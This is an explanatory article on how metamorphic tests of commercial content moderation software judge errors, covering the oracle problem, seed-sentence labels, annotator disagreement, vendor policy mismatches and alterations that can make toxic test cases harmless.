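# How tests of moderation software decide what counts as an error: labelled seed sentences and classifier filters

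## Why moderation tests need a substitute for human labels

Content moderation software screens the texts, images, videos and sound recordings that people post on online platforms. It labels each item separately, usually as "toxic" or "non-toxic", and the platform then blocks toxic items or puts a warning in front of them. "Toxic" covers harmful material in general, chiefly hate speech and abuse, malicious advertising, and pornography. Commercial products usually combine neural networks with hand-written rules, according to *Validating Multimedia Content Moderation Software via Semantic Fusion* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023). For instance, the Chinese company Baidu's service uses a deep neural network and a huge list of banned words.

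The software can go wrong in two directions. It can flag something harmless, so that an innocent post disappears, or it can let something toxic through. The second mistake is a miss, and the miss rate is the fraction of truly toxic items that the software lets through:

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{toxic items let through}}{\text{all truly toxic items}}$$

Even a small error rate produces many wrong verdicts on a large platform. *MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023), a paper on text moderation from largely the same group, gives as background a figure of about 500 million Twitter posts a day in 2020. If moderation software misjudged 0.01% of those posts, it would make 50,000 errors a day.

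Calculating the miss rate requires knowing which items are truly toxic, because they form its denominator. A person can read and label posts collected from a platform. But developers have already used the good labelled collections to build the software, as Wang and colleagues point out in the multimedia paper, so testers generate large amounts of fresh material. A program takes a sentence of the form "[group] are [insult]" and rewords it or moves part of it into a picture, producing a new file that nobody has looked at. Even if a person labelled the original sentence, testers make a further claim when they apply that label to the new file.

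### The oracle problem

Software testers met this difficulty long before moderation software existed. They call the program they are testing the system under test, and they use the term test oracle for any means of deciding whether its output on a test case is correct. In their survey *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering, 2015), Barr, Harman and colleagues write that researchers had spent nearly four decades improving ways to generate test inputs automatically, but that none of those advances helps with checking what the program does with the inputs.

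That gap is the oracle problem. In *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues distinguish two forms of it: either no oracle exists, or one exists but takes too many resources to use. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker gave the classic description of the first form. She called some programs "non-testable" because people write them to find answers they don't already know.

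Moderation software shows both forms of the oracle problem to some extent. Weyuker's description fits because a platform that already knew which posts were toxic would not need a classifier. But most people can read a single post and form an opinion, so moderation is mainly a case of the second form. People can serve as the oracle, but they have to be paid for their time.

### Where a verdict can come from

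The MTTM paper shows how much work human labels take. Wang and colleagues drew 2,000 messages at random from public collections and recruited three annotators, all proficient in English and Chinese, to label every message independently. The annotators first went through extensive guidelines, test tasks and training sessions. The majority opinion became the final label, and 1,476 messages were labelled toxic. The 2,000 labels took 6,000 readings, so a million generated cases would take three million. Terragni (2026) writes in *From Untestable to Testable* that real confidence in software built on large language models often requires tests on millions of inputs, and that hiring enough annotators for that is often not feasible.

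Machine-made cases may also take longer to label. Barr and colleagues observe that people need more time to check arbitrary generated inputs than familiar ones, because they first have to work out what they are looking at. Some testers have given the job to many paid online workers, but found it hard to present the task in a way the workers understood.

A written specification, where one exists, can replace the human labeller. If a service must flag every message containing a word from a certain list, a tester can generate ten thousand messages with listed words in them and know the right verdict for each without reading any. But this rule can't identify abuse written in ordinary words, which is common. In the MTTM paper, Wang and colleagues note that dictionaries and hand-written rules can hardly handle implicit abuse and sarcasm. A platform's full policy covers more cases, but it is written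 for human readers, and such policies tend to be too incomplete and ambiguous for a program to apply directly.

Testers can also compare the system with a second program. Barr and colleagues trace this idea, the pseudo-oracle, to Davis and Weyuker. A different team writes its own version of the program, and the tester checks that both versions give the same output. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (Seca, 2021) describes a related practice called differential testing, in which the tester feeds one input to several similar applications and looks for differences. A tester of moderation software could send the same post to two companies' services. If one flags it and the other lets it pass, at least one of them seems to have made a mistake.

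The comparison does not reveal which one. It may not even reveal a mistake, since commercial products differ a good deal in what they set out to detect, and two services can disagree because their policies do. When both let the post through, the tester learns nothing about whether they share a blind spot. Taking a majority vote among more services settles the disagreements, but it offers no protection against an insult that most of them overlook. Seca mentions a similar limit in CRADLE, a tool that compares deep-learning software: a discrepancy may come from a programming fault or from an inconsistent label in the data, and a person still has to find out which. (Testers of moderation software also use classifiers as filters, to decide which material stays in the test at all.)

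The last option is to test metamorphic relations, which are rules about how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a given way. The tester doesn't need to know the right output for any single input. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the method, and one of its examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to check that a path is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x. So the tester runs the program, swaps the endpoints and runs it again. If the first run returns 12 and the second returns 14, the program has an error, even though the tester doesn't know the true distance.

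Chen and colleagues add that this test does not apply when the links have a direction. In a town with one-way streets, the routes there and back can differ in length even when the program is correct. Every metamorphic relation depends on some fact about the subject matter, and a tester who applies the relation where that fact does not hold will report errors that do not exist.

An example from moderation is the rule that a toxic sentence should get the same verdict whether it is written or spoken in a recording. DUO, the testing tool in the multimedia paper, relies on a rule of this type for text it moves into images and videos.

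### A verdict without a label

The rule "the label must stay the same" is the simplest metamorphic relation, and a harmless case shows how much it can do. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, use a program that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative. The source input, $x_1$, is "The movie is good." The tester replaces one word to make the follow-up input, $x_2$: "The movie is excellent." If $f(x)$ stands for the label that a correct program gives to $x$, the relation is

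$$f(x_1) = f(x_2)$$

The tester runs the program on both sentences and compares the outputs. If it returns "positive" for the first and "neutral" for the second, the outputs break the relation, and the tester records a failure without anyone having labelled either sentence.

The tester cannot tell from the mismatch alone which of the two labels is wrong. And if the program had wrongly called both sentences negative, the relation would have held and the test would have passed. Satisfying the relation is necessary for a program to be correct, but not sufficient.

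In exchange, the tester can apply a relation, once written, to as many pairs of inputs as a computer can produce. Terragni's group implemented 36 relations for language tasks and used them to run roughly 560,000 tests on three large language models.

Moderation testers ask for a little more than equality. In the MTTM paper, Wang and colleagues start from a seed sentence, which is a sentence that the tester takes to be toxic, and alter it to make the test case. They expect the same label for both, and they expect that label to be "toxic":

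$$f(\text{seed}) = f(\text{test case}) = \text{toxic}$$

The second equals sign sets the expected verdict to "toxic", so the tester can say which verdict is wrong. A test case that the software labels "non-toxic" counts as an error, however the software classified the seed. This requires two assumptions that the film example did not need: that the seed really is toxic and that the altered sentence is still toxic. A generated test case is valid if it really is toxic, as the tester assumed its seed to be.

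### How an oracle can be wrong

*The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats an oracle as a tool that helps a tester decide whether a program passed, and that sometimes points to the wrong decision. It can do so in two ways. A false alarm is a reported error that is not one, because the system's verdict was right and the oracle's was wrong. The opposite mistake is an unnoticed error: the system got it wrong and the oracle let the result pass. (Testers sometimes call this a miss as well, but here a miss is always the moderation software's own failure to catch something toxic.)

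Barr and colleagues state the same distinction formally. They imagine an oracle $G$, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer but which nobody has except in trivial cases. A real oracle $D$ is sound if it accepts only correct behaviour, so that $D(a) \Rightarrow G(a)$ for any test run $a$. It is complete if it accepts all correct behaviour, so that $G(a) \Rightarrow D(a)$. An unsound oracle therefore lets some errors go unnoticed, and an incomplete one raises false alarms. In general, no real oracle is both sound and complete.

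For an oracle that expects "toxic" every time, there are only four possibilities:

| The generated case really is | Verdict of the system under test | Result of the test | Is the result right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| toxic | non-toxic | error | yes, a real miss |
| toxic | toxic | pass | yes |
| harmless | non-toxic | error | no, a false alarm |
| harmless | toxic | pass | no, an unnoticed error |

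Both mistakes occur in the rows where the case is harmless. An oracle of this design is right about every valid test case and wrong about every invalid one, so its accuracy depends entirely on the share of generated cases that are valid.

False alarms are common enough in this kind of testing to matter. When Terragni's group checked 937 violations of their relations by hand, around 62% were real faults and about 350 were false alarms. He considers that comparable to earlier metamorphic testing of language software. The figure covers many different language tasks, so it is not an estimate for moderation in particular. But the main cause he gives, transformations that accidentally change the meaning, can affect altered toxic sentences too.

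### The error finding rate

Testers of moderation software usually sum up their results in one number, the error finding rate or EFR. Both of the 2023 papers define it the same way:

$$\text{EFR} = \frac{\text{number of misclassified test cases}}{\text{number of generated test cases}}$$

*Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (2025) still uses the measure and reports average error finding rates (EFRs) between 16.7% and 51.1% for five commercial services.

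The tester does not know the true label of each case, so the EFR treats the oracle's label as correct. Since the oracle's label is always "toxic", the EFR in practice counts a case as "misclassified" whenever the system labels it non-toxic.

In a made-up test with 100 generated cases, the system labels 40 as non-toxic, so the test reports 40 errors and an EFR of 40%. If people then read all 100 and find that ten of those 40 are harmless and the other 90 cases are toxic, the system missed 30 of 90 toxic cases, a miss rate of about 33%. The other ten reported errors were false alarms. The EFR is still 40%, because its formula has no term for the oracle's mistakes.

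## The seed sentence as a substitute for a human label

DUO, the testing tool from the multimedia paper, produces images and videos that are meant to be toxic. Nobody labels these files, so the tester takes the correct verdict for each one from a short written sentence that comes with it. How reliable the verdict is depends on where the sentence came from.

### How DUO makes a seed and a test case

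Wang and colleagues started from six hand-labelled datasets, one English and one Chinese for each kind of toxicity. The English hate speech came from the Social Bias corpus, which has 150,000 annotations of social media posts. The Chinese hate speech came from Dirty, a dataset of 2,500 abusive and sexual sentences. The advertising came from phone messages and the shopping site Taobao, and the pornography came from sexual text messages and online novels.

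DUO does not reuse the sentences in these datasets. It takes single words from them and ranks the words by a score called TF-IDF, which is high for a word that is frequent in one document but rare across the collection. The usual form of the score for a word $w$ in a document $d$ is

$$\text{tf-idf}(w,d) = \text{tf}(w,d) \times \log\frac{N}{\text{df}(w)}$$

Here $\text{tf}(w,d)$ is how often the word occurs in the document, $N$ is the number of documents, and $\text{df}(w)$ is the number of documents that contain the word. If a word occurs in nearly every document, the logarithm is close to zero and so is the score. The aim is to find words that are common in toxic texts and rare in ordinary ones. DUO keeps the 20 highest-scoring words from each dataset as its keywords.

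It then puts two keywords into a template. There is one template for each kind of toxicity:

| Kind of toxicity | Template | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | "A is/are B" | a group | a negative noun or adjective |
| Malicious advertising | "A: B" | a product | contact details |
| Pornography | "A your/my B" | a verb | a sexual body part |

To find out which slot a keyword fits, DUO retrieves five sentences that contain it. Language software tags the word in each sentence as a noun, verb or adjective and checks whether it names a group, and DUO decides by a vote among the five results. For the insult slot, a service from Google (for English) or Baidu (for Chinese) must also rate the word's sentiment as negative. The words in the two slots must differ, because a sentence like "monkey is monkey" is not an insult.

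Wang and colleagues generated 100 pairs for each of three kinds of toxicity in each of two languages, or 600 pairs in total. The 100 English hate speech pairs use at most 20 different keywords, so the same words recur often. Combining ten groups with ten insults would be enough to produce 100 pairs.

DUO then splits each pair across different media. For the pair ([group], [insult]), it might find a photograph of the group and print the insult on it, or show the photograph in a video while a synthetic voice speaks the insult. The joining word "are" goes into the text or the sound. The photograph alone is harmless, and a viewer has to combine the parts to understand the insult.

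Last, DUO fills the template with the same pair and keeps the result, "[group] are [insult]", beside the file. This is the seed sentence. DUO expects the system under test to flag the file, just as it should flag the seed, and reports an error if the file gets through. (Seeds that the vendor's own text moderation calls non-toxic drop out before the test.)

### Template seeds and dataset seeds

For MTTM, the text-testing tool, Wang and colleagues instead used whole sentences from labelled datasets as seeds. They chose the datasets with the most citations or the most stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Five of the six datasets also supplied DUO's keywords. The sixth, which MTTM uses for abuse in English, is a collection of tweets called HateOffensive.

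Somebody is supposed to have read the dataset seed that a tester alters, but nobody has read a template seed. People labelled the posts in which DUO found its keywords, but a post's label doesn't carry over to a new sentence made from two of those keywords. "[group] are [insult]" is toxic because of its form, and the tester relies on the claim that almost any words that fit the two slots will produce an insult.

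A tester can check a single template and 20 keywords in a few minutes, but checking a dataset means rereading thousands of posts. The dataset does contain sentences that people really wrote, including the slang, jokes and half-finished thoughts that a template leaves out.

### The argument behind a reported error

Whichever kind of seed the tester uses, a reported error is the conclusion of a short argument:

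1. The seed sentence is toxic.
2. The alteration preserves the toxicity, so the test case is toxic as well.
3. The policy of the system under test covers content of this kind.
4. Therefore, if the system does not flag the test case, it has made an error.

Wang and colleagues state the first two premises in both papers. They touch on the premise about policy only indirectly, when they leave out products that offer no detection for a given kind of content.

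A harmless seed leads to false alarms. If the vendor's policy has a gap, a test case may be toxic by any reader's standard even though the software did what its vendor designed it to do. A tester can still criticise the vendor, but the fault is in the policy, because a classifier that followed it perfectly would also fail the test. The premise about alterations depends on how the tester changes the sentence, so it needs separate evidence.

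### How people labelled the HateOffensive tweets

HateOffensive shows how much a tester's description of a dataset's labels can leave out. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) created the dataset in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* to separate hate speech from language that is merely offensive. They began with Hatebase, a list of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech. From 85.4 million tweets, they randomly sampled about 25,000 that contained a term from the list.

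Paid online workers then sorted each tweet into one of three classes: hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. Their instructions were to consider the context and not to assume that a particular word, however offensive, made a tweet hate speech. At least three workers coded each tweet, and the majority decided its label. Tweets without a majority got no label, which left 24,802 labelled tweets.

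| Label | Share by majority | Share by unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 5% | 1.3% |
| Offensive, not hate speech | 76% | 53% |
| Neither | 16.6% | 11.8% |

Wang and colleagues' MTTM paper describes the same collection as "24,802 English hate speech sentences". By majority label, only about 1,240 of the tweets are hate speech, and about 4,100 are neither hateful nor offensive. Some of those 4,100 are in the collection only because they contain words like "bird" and "charlie", which Hatebase lists but people seldom use hatefully.

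MTTM looks for abuse in general, and offensive language can count as abuse, so a tester might accept about 81% of the tweets as toxic. Even then, if the tester drew 100 seeds at random from the whole collection and left them unaltered, a system that flagged every hateful or offensive tweet and nothing else would "fail" on about 17 of them. If the vendor's policy covered only hate speech, a system that followed it perfectly would "fail" on about 95.

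The MTTM experiments were less exposed to this problem. The testers started from 1,633 English abuse sentences and dropped those that the system under test had classified as non-toxic. These steps may well have removed most of the harmless tweets. The 2,000 messages that MTTM's annotators labelled can't be used to check this, because that sample also drew on a phone-message dataset that includes legitimate messages.

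Some of the majority labels look wrong too. Davidson and colleagues found a tweet whose author called for a boycott over a sports team's racist name. The tweet contained the name, which is a slur. Coders had labelled it hate speech, although its author was arguing against racism. The researchers suspect that coders skimmed such tweets and picked out words without considering context. They also found a few hateful tweets the coders had missed.

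### What happens when people label the data again

When a classifier and a dataset's label disagree, someone has to reread the post to tell which is wrong. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier on HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 posts labelled "hate speech", "offensive" or "normal". It matched the labels on 69.6% of the test posts. In the accuracy score, the other 30% or so count as the classifier's mistakes, though some of those posts may be mislabelled.

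A moderation test has the same weakness. The tester reports only the cases where the system's verdict differs from the expected one, so a small share of mislabelled seeds can produce a large share of the reported errors. If 5 of 100 seeds labelled harmful are actually harmless and the system judges all 100 correctly, the report will contain five errors, all of them false alarms.

*Digital Guardians* (2025) re-annotated a test set of German newspaper readers' comments and found that the opposite mistake, hate speech labelled as harmless, was more common there. To save work, the researchers had the language model GPT-4o classify each comment three times, and sent only the comments where its majority verdict differed from the existing label to three human annotators. The annotators, working independently and blind, agreed with GPT-4o in about 64% of these cases. The number of comments labelled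 as hate speech rose from 329 to 401, or from 20.7% to 25.2% of the set.

Hate speech mislabelled as harmless matters little when choosing seeds, because the tester draws only from the toxic class. A harmless comment mislabelled as toxic can cause a false alarm, but the net increase in comments labelled hate speech suggests that this mistake was the rarer one in this dataset. The procedure could not find mistakes that GPT-4o and the original annotators shared, so the true number of errors may be higher.

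Some datasets had little checking of their human labels from the start. The survey *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) lists 14 hate speech datasets in which a single annotator labelled some or all of the items.

The closest parallel to DUO's method appears in *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), which re-annotated data from five toxicity datasets. It found some noise in all the labels but called those of one dataset, ToxiGen, "particularly noisy". A language model wrote ToxiGen's statements from prompts, and each statement took its label from its prompt, on the assumption that a toxic prompt would produce a toxic statement. *TRuST* attributes the noise to that assumption. A fixed template is far less likely than a language model to produce text that doesn't match its label, so the labels on DUO's seeds are probably much more accurate than ToxiGen's. Still, in both cases a text gets its label from the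 material used to make it.

### Disagreement that better labelling won't remove

A bad label is often not simply a mistake that a more careful reader could correct, as assumed so far. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) reviews research that challenges the assumption that every item has one correct label. In one related task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, people kept disagreeing as researchers collected more ratings, and noise alone could not explain the disagreement.

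Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, measured the disagreement in HateXplain, where three online workers labelled each post. The three did not all choose the same label for 48.7% of the training posts. In the test set, 950 posts had split votes, and in 405 of these the workers disagreed only about whether the post was hate speech or merely offensive.

A tester who counts both hate speech and offensive posts as toxic can ignore the 405 posts on which the workers split but nobody voted "normal". The remaining split votes are a problem, because at least one worker called the post normal. The published counts give a rough estimate of how many potential seeds this affects. The test set has 1,142 posts with a toxic label, 594 for hate speech and 548 for offensive language. The workers split on 672 of them, and subtracting the 405 leaves 267. So about 23%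 of the posts with a toxic label had at least one worker out of three who called them normal.

Muhumuza and colleagues tested whether these readers were careless, using the posts that divided workers between "hate speech" and "offensive". HateXplain also records the words that each worker highlighted as the reason for a label. Workers who chose different labels often highlighted much the same words, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same ones. This is consistent with workers noticing the same insult but disagreeing about whether it amounts to hate speech. The researchers acknowledge that with only three workers per post, they can't rule out misreading in any given case. The check also doesn't cover posts that any worker called normal.

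Giving annotators a shared definition helps, but they still disagree. In *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025), three of the researchers relabelled posts using the United Nations definition of hate speech and written standards for each class. They measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They reached 0.71 for sentiment about a topic and 0.68 for a person's stance, but only 0.52 for hate speech.

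They also note that a user's other posts can help in judging the current one. This is a problem for seeds, which come without an author, a conversation or an audience. But annotators can still disagree when they see the conversation. The annotators of *ToxiREX* (2026) labelled comments in context, and their agreement scores for toxicity ranged from 0.32 to 0.60. When they reviewed their disagreements, they attributed some to error. They also had categories for cases where both answers were correct, for disagreements that followed from an earlier one, and for cases that none of these explanations fitted.

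### When the vendor's policy differs from the label

Even a label that everyone accepts depends on the dataset's definition, and the vendor may use a different one. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw, which Google's parent company owns. Definitions and sub-categories of hate speech varied widely between datasets and services. Some category names did not match their definitions, and some services gave no clear definitions.

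Part of the difficulty is that "toxic" is a broader label than "hate speech". One common definition of toxicity, quoted by Hartmann and colleagues, covers any rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that might make someone leave a discussion. Hate speech usually targets a group. "You are a complete [insult]", addressed to another user, is toxic by that definition but is not hate speech under most definitions. If a tester takes this sentence from a toxicity dataset and sends it to a hate speech detector, the detector is right to let it through.

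Hartmann and colleagues had to match the categories by hand. They listed each service's categories, decided which ones fitted each dataset's labels, and used the highest score among those. This makes the comparison as fair as it can be, but someone still has to judge which categories fit.

The services also return scores, and the customer decides what to do with them. If a service gives a post 0.72 for hate speech, a platform with a threshold of 0.7 will flag it and a platform with a threshold of 0.8 will not. Some platforms send scores near the threshold to a human moderator. So a test can report an error that depends on a setting the tester chose. One result in the audit suggests that settings matter in practice. On ToxiGen, Jigsaw's Perspective API got only 61.6% of the verdicts right, but it gave a randomly chosen toxic statement a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one about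 83% of the time. This second measure, the AUC, does not depend on any threshold. The service could often rank the statements correctly even though the threshold put many of them on the wrong side.

Wang and colleagues left the most obvious mismatches out of the DUO experiments by not testing products on content they had no detection for. This excluded advertisements for Amazon's product, advertisements and hateful images for Google's, and hateful and abusive images for Tencent's.

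They can also point out that a seed stays in the test only if the vendor's text service flags it. This is evidence that the vendor objects to the sentence as text, but weaker evidence about its policy on images. Google's text service flagged most of DUO's hate speech seeds, although Google's image product had no category for hate. A tester who inferred the image policy from the text policy would have blamed the image product for missing something Google never claimed it could detect.

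Smaller differences of this sort are harder to spot. Wang and colleagues suggest that several Chinese services did worse on advertisements than on pornography because the companies earn much of their money from advertising, users often share advertisements, and advertisements are considered less toxic in Chinese culture. In the MTTM paper, Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that Perspective API did worse on abuse than on pornography because people take swear words less seriously on informal occasions. If these guesses about the vendors' priorities are right, some of the reported errors come from a policy more lenient than the testers' own, and the argument for calling them errors no longer holds.

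### Three difficult seeds

Suppose a dataset labels the post "I love my [slurs], see you all tonight" as "toxic". Members of the insulted group often reclaim such words, using them among themselves to show friendship or pride. The same post could be an insult if an outsider wrote it.

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked people from the groups concerned to judge such posts. They chose 100 posts for each of three slurs, and six to nine people judged each set. The annotators said whether they would want a moderation model to report each post if its author belonged to the group, and whether they would if the author did not. Their answers changed with the assumed author. They also disagreed with one another, and Krippendorff's alpha for these questions never rose above 0.25. Chance and colleagues recruited through networks for AI researchers, and they do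 not claim that the results of this small study generalise. The results still give testers reason to doubt that annotators from the right community will settle the label.

The correct verdict for a post like this depends on the text $x$ and on its context $c$, which includes the author. If $g(x, c)$ is that verdict, a tester who uses $x$ as a seed assumes that

$$g(x, c) = \text{toxic}$$

for every context in which the system might reasonably interpret the sentence. For the post above, this is false. Chance and colleagues compared the annotators' answers with the scores of Perspective API, which sees only the text. For one of the slurs, the average gap between the score and the share of annotators who would report the post was 0.14 if they imagined an outsider as the author, and 0.42 if they imagined a member of the group. The service behaved roughly as though an outsider had written everything.

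"A man on the bus told me that [group] are [insult]" contains one of DUO's seeds word for word, but the speaker is reporting abuse, perhaps as its victim. A hurried annotator might label the post toxic, as happened with the tweet about the team name.

If that post becomes a seed, the test can reward the wrong system, because it passes a service that flags the post for the insult alone and counts an error against one that recognises the quotation and allows the post. Seeds of this kind would hide a fault that Hartmann and colleagues found in the commercial services they audited, which flagged too much counter-speech, meaning replies that challenge hate speech and often repeat its wording.

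DUO's rules for the hate speech template allow pairs that don't insult the group. The rules require a group, a negative noun or adjective, and two different words. "[group] are persecuted" and "[group] are afraid" both meet these conditions. The adjectives are negative because they describe something bad that happens to the group, and either sentence might come from a human rights report. Whether any of DUO's pairs had this defect depends on the 20 keywords. The vendor's text service would probably let such a sentence pass, in which case the seed would drop out of the test.

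The advertising template is more doubtful. Wang and colleagues define malicious advertisements as those with illegal purposes, such as scams and malware. But the template "A: B" only joins a product to contact details, and their example products are tobacco and alcohol. "Alcohol: [phone number]" could be an advertisement from a licensed shop. It breaks a rule in a country or on a platform that bans alcohol advertising, but may break none elsewhere, so a reader can't tell from the sentence alone whether it is acceptable.

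### Blatant seeds and their cost

Testers can reasonably answer most of these objections by using seeds so blatant that hardly anyone would argue about them. "[group] are [insult]", with a well-known group and a crude insult, has no quotation marks, irony or friendly greeting around it, and no story in which the speaker might be the victim. A reader could still invent a context that makes the sentence harmless, but has no reason to when the file contains nothing else. The people Wang and colleagues recruited to rate a sample of DUO's finished files also mostly agreed that the files were toxic.

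This reply works well for the hate speech template. It also helps with policy, since a vendor that claims to detect hate speech can hardly say that its rules don't cover a plain insult against an ethnic group. A single confirmed failure on such a sentence shows that a product has a weakness.

A test built from these seed sentences covers a small and unusual part of the toxic content on a platform. Like a list of banned words, it leaves out hate expressed through stereotype, sarcasm or insinuation. For example, a sentence can claim that the darker a person's skin, the less the person is worth without using a slur or swear word, and that sentence doesn't fit the template "A is/are B" as DUO fills it in.

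Hartmann and colleagues' audit suggests that this part is where the services struggle most. They tested the same five services on Civil Comments, a dataset with mostly explicit toxicity, and on two datasets of implicit hate speech, ToxiGen and the Social Bias corpus. All five had a higher miss rate on both of the implicit datasets:

| Service | Civil Comments | ToxiGen | Social Bias corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
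| Amazon | 8.1% | 51.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 1.8% | 35.5% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 28.1% | 63.9% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 25.6% | 33.2% | 53.4% |
| Perspective API | 20.9% | 75.4% | 55% |

The figures depend on the datasets' labels, which have their own problems, and the datasets also differ in other ways, such as text length. Hartmann and colleagues urge caution about ToxiGen because it is partly synthetic. But the Social Bias corpus consists of real posts, and every service also missed more there than on Civil Comments.

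The Social Bias corpus also supplied DUO's English hate speech keywords. The corpus's annotators had written down what posts implied about different groups, which the posts often didn't say openly. DUO picks out 20 frequent words and joins them into direct insults, so it doesn't test the services on the implications that made the corpus hard for them.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that using one template and a few keywords per kind of toxicity is a limitation, and they propose adding more. That would widen the test, but readers will disagree more often about whether a seed is toxic as the new templates get closer to sarcasm or insinuation. The tester would then need people to check the seeds, which were supposed to make that work unnecessary.

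Another way is to take real posts and keep only those on which all the annotators agreed, as Hartmann and colleagues did for their overall results on Civil Comments and ToxiGen. This keeps more of the variety of real language than a template can, and a person has read every seed. But requiring unanimity removes a lot of data. Only about 320 of the 24,802 tweets in HateOffensive would remain as hate speech. The test would also leave out the posts that divided the annotators, which a moderation system still has to judge.

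## When the alteration changes the meaning

A seed that every reader judges toxic can still produce a harmless test case. A misspelling, a picture behind the words or a synthetic voice may weaken the insult or make it unrecognisable.

Testers know about this risk. *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presents OASIS, a tool that turns toxic sentences into images and alters the images in 21 ways. The first threat the paper lists to its own results is that a heavily altered case may no longer be toxic, which would cause false alarms. The DUO paper and the audio paper contain the same warning.

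Preserving toxicity is slightly different from preserving meaning. Replacing one group's name with another's in "[group] are [insult]" changes the meaning but leaves the sentence just as toxic, while replacing the insult with a mild near-synonym hardly changes the meaning but may remove the toxicity. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, describe a similar effect in harmless text. Replacing "tallest" with "highest" in a question about buildings doesn't change the answer, but replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may raise its score from a program that measures how positive reviews are. Because an alteration that is safe in one kind of test can be unsafe in another, testers of moderation software can't simply borrow a list of "meaning-preserving" changes from other fields.

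### How a toxic seed produces a harmless case

Some alterations change the meaning outright. Cho and colleagues describe a program that adds spelling mistakes. It turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?", which nobody can fairly be expected to answer.

MTTM and MTAM, the tool in the audio paper, can both replace a toxic word with one that sounds similar, and the replacement may be a real word. People who know the convention still recognise the insult. Everyone else reads or hears "[group] are [ordinary word]", which is strange but not abusive. Whether the altered sentence is toxic depends on the audience, which the tester has not specified.

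Added text can also change the meaning. One of MTTM's alterations places a harmless sentence before or after the seed. The tool picks the sentence at random from a small stock, so it will usually be unrelated to the insult. But if the sentence were "A stranger shouted this at my mother", the insult would become part of a complaint about abuse.

Other alterations leave the words unchanged but make them hard to read or hear. One alteration in OASIS mirrors the image. Wang and colleagues write that mirrored text is hard for people to understand too, and that users have to flip the picture back, for instance with photo editing software, before they can read it.

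It is debatable whether a mirrored insult should count as toxic. One reason to count it is that people do post such images. In a preliminary study, Wang and colleagues' annotators found 240 toxic images that had been deliberately altered to avoid moderation, and 7.5% of these were mirrored. The intended audience presumably knows how to read them. But a user who scrolls past sees only unreadable marks, and the usual reason for moderating a post is its effect on the people who see it.

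The commercial products had error rates of 86% to 100% on mirrored images. This is a serious weakness if toxic text is still toxic when mirrored, but if it isn't, nearly all of those reported errors are false alarms.

To keep its test cases readable, DUO makes the printed text about as large as the main object in the picture, rejects positions where the two overlap by more than 30%, and outlines each letter so it stands out from the background. It also puts the first half of the sentence above or to the left of the second half, because people read in that order.

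These rules don't affect the tone of the picture. DUO finds its pictures with an image search and uses recognition software to check that the main object matches the keyword, so a cartoon of the right object passes. Wang and colleagues report that their annotators judged a few images non-toxic, and suggest that a "lovely cartoon image" sometimes made the content feel less offensive. In such cases the viewer understands the insult but takes it as milder than the seed.

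Softened cases are the hardest to settle, because a platform's policy may forbid an insult even beside a cute picture. An annotator who says a cartoon does not feel offensive is reporting a reaction, and the policy may not depend on reactions. If the policy forbids the cartoon, the software was wrong to let it through, and the annotator's "non-toxic" label is mistaken.

### How the testers checked their cases

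For all four tools, people checked the finished cases by rating how far they agreed that each case was toxic, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

| Tool | Cases in the sample | Annotators | Mean toxicity | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTTM | 1,100 sentences | 2 | 4.51 | 0.81 |
| OASIS | 210 images | 20 | 4.46 | 0.81 |
| DUO, English | 120 images and videos | 20 | 4.19 | 0.84 |
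| DUO, Chinese | 120 images and videos | 20 | 4.29 | 0.81 |
| MTAM | 2,000 pairs of audio clips | 3 | 4.91 | 0.83 |

The procedures differed in ways that affect how far the scores can be trusted. For MTTM, Wang and colleagues trained two annotators and gave them 100 sentences for each of the 11 alterations. The researchers shuffled these with the original sentences and showed them one at a time, so that annotators did not see an altered insult next to the plain version. This precaution is sensible because people who have just read the original can often make out words they would otherwise find illegible. *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* describes the same precaution for its clips, which the researchers drew at random from 22,071.

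DUO's annotators had no such protection. Wang and colleagues first asked them whether each image or video meant the same as "the sentence", which they had to know in order to answer, and then asked them to rate the toxicity. Someone who has read "[group] are [insult]" will probably find that message in a photograph with one printed word on it, but an ordinary user who never sees the sentence might not.

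That extra question provides useful evidence about tone. The English cases scored 4.46 for having the same meaning as the seed but only 4.19 for toxicity, and the Chinese cases scored 4.59 and 4.29. Some cases may have kept their meaning but lost some of their force. Some of the seeds may also have been only mildly toxic to begin with, as "Alcohol: [phone number]" may be. Nobody rated the seeds on their own, so we can't tell from the scores whether either explanation is right.

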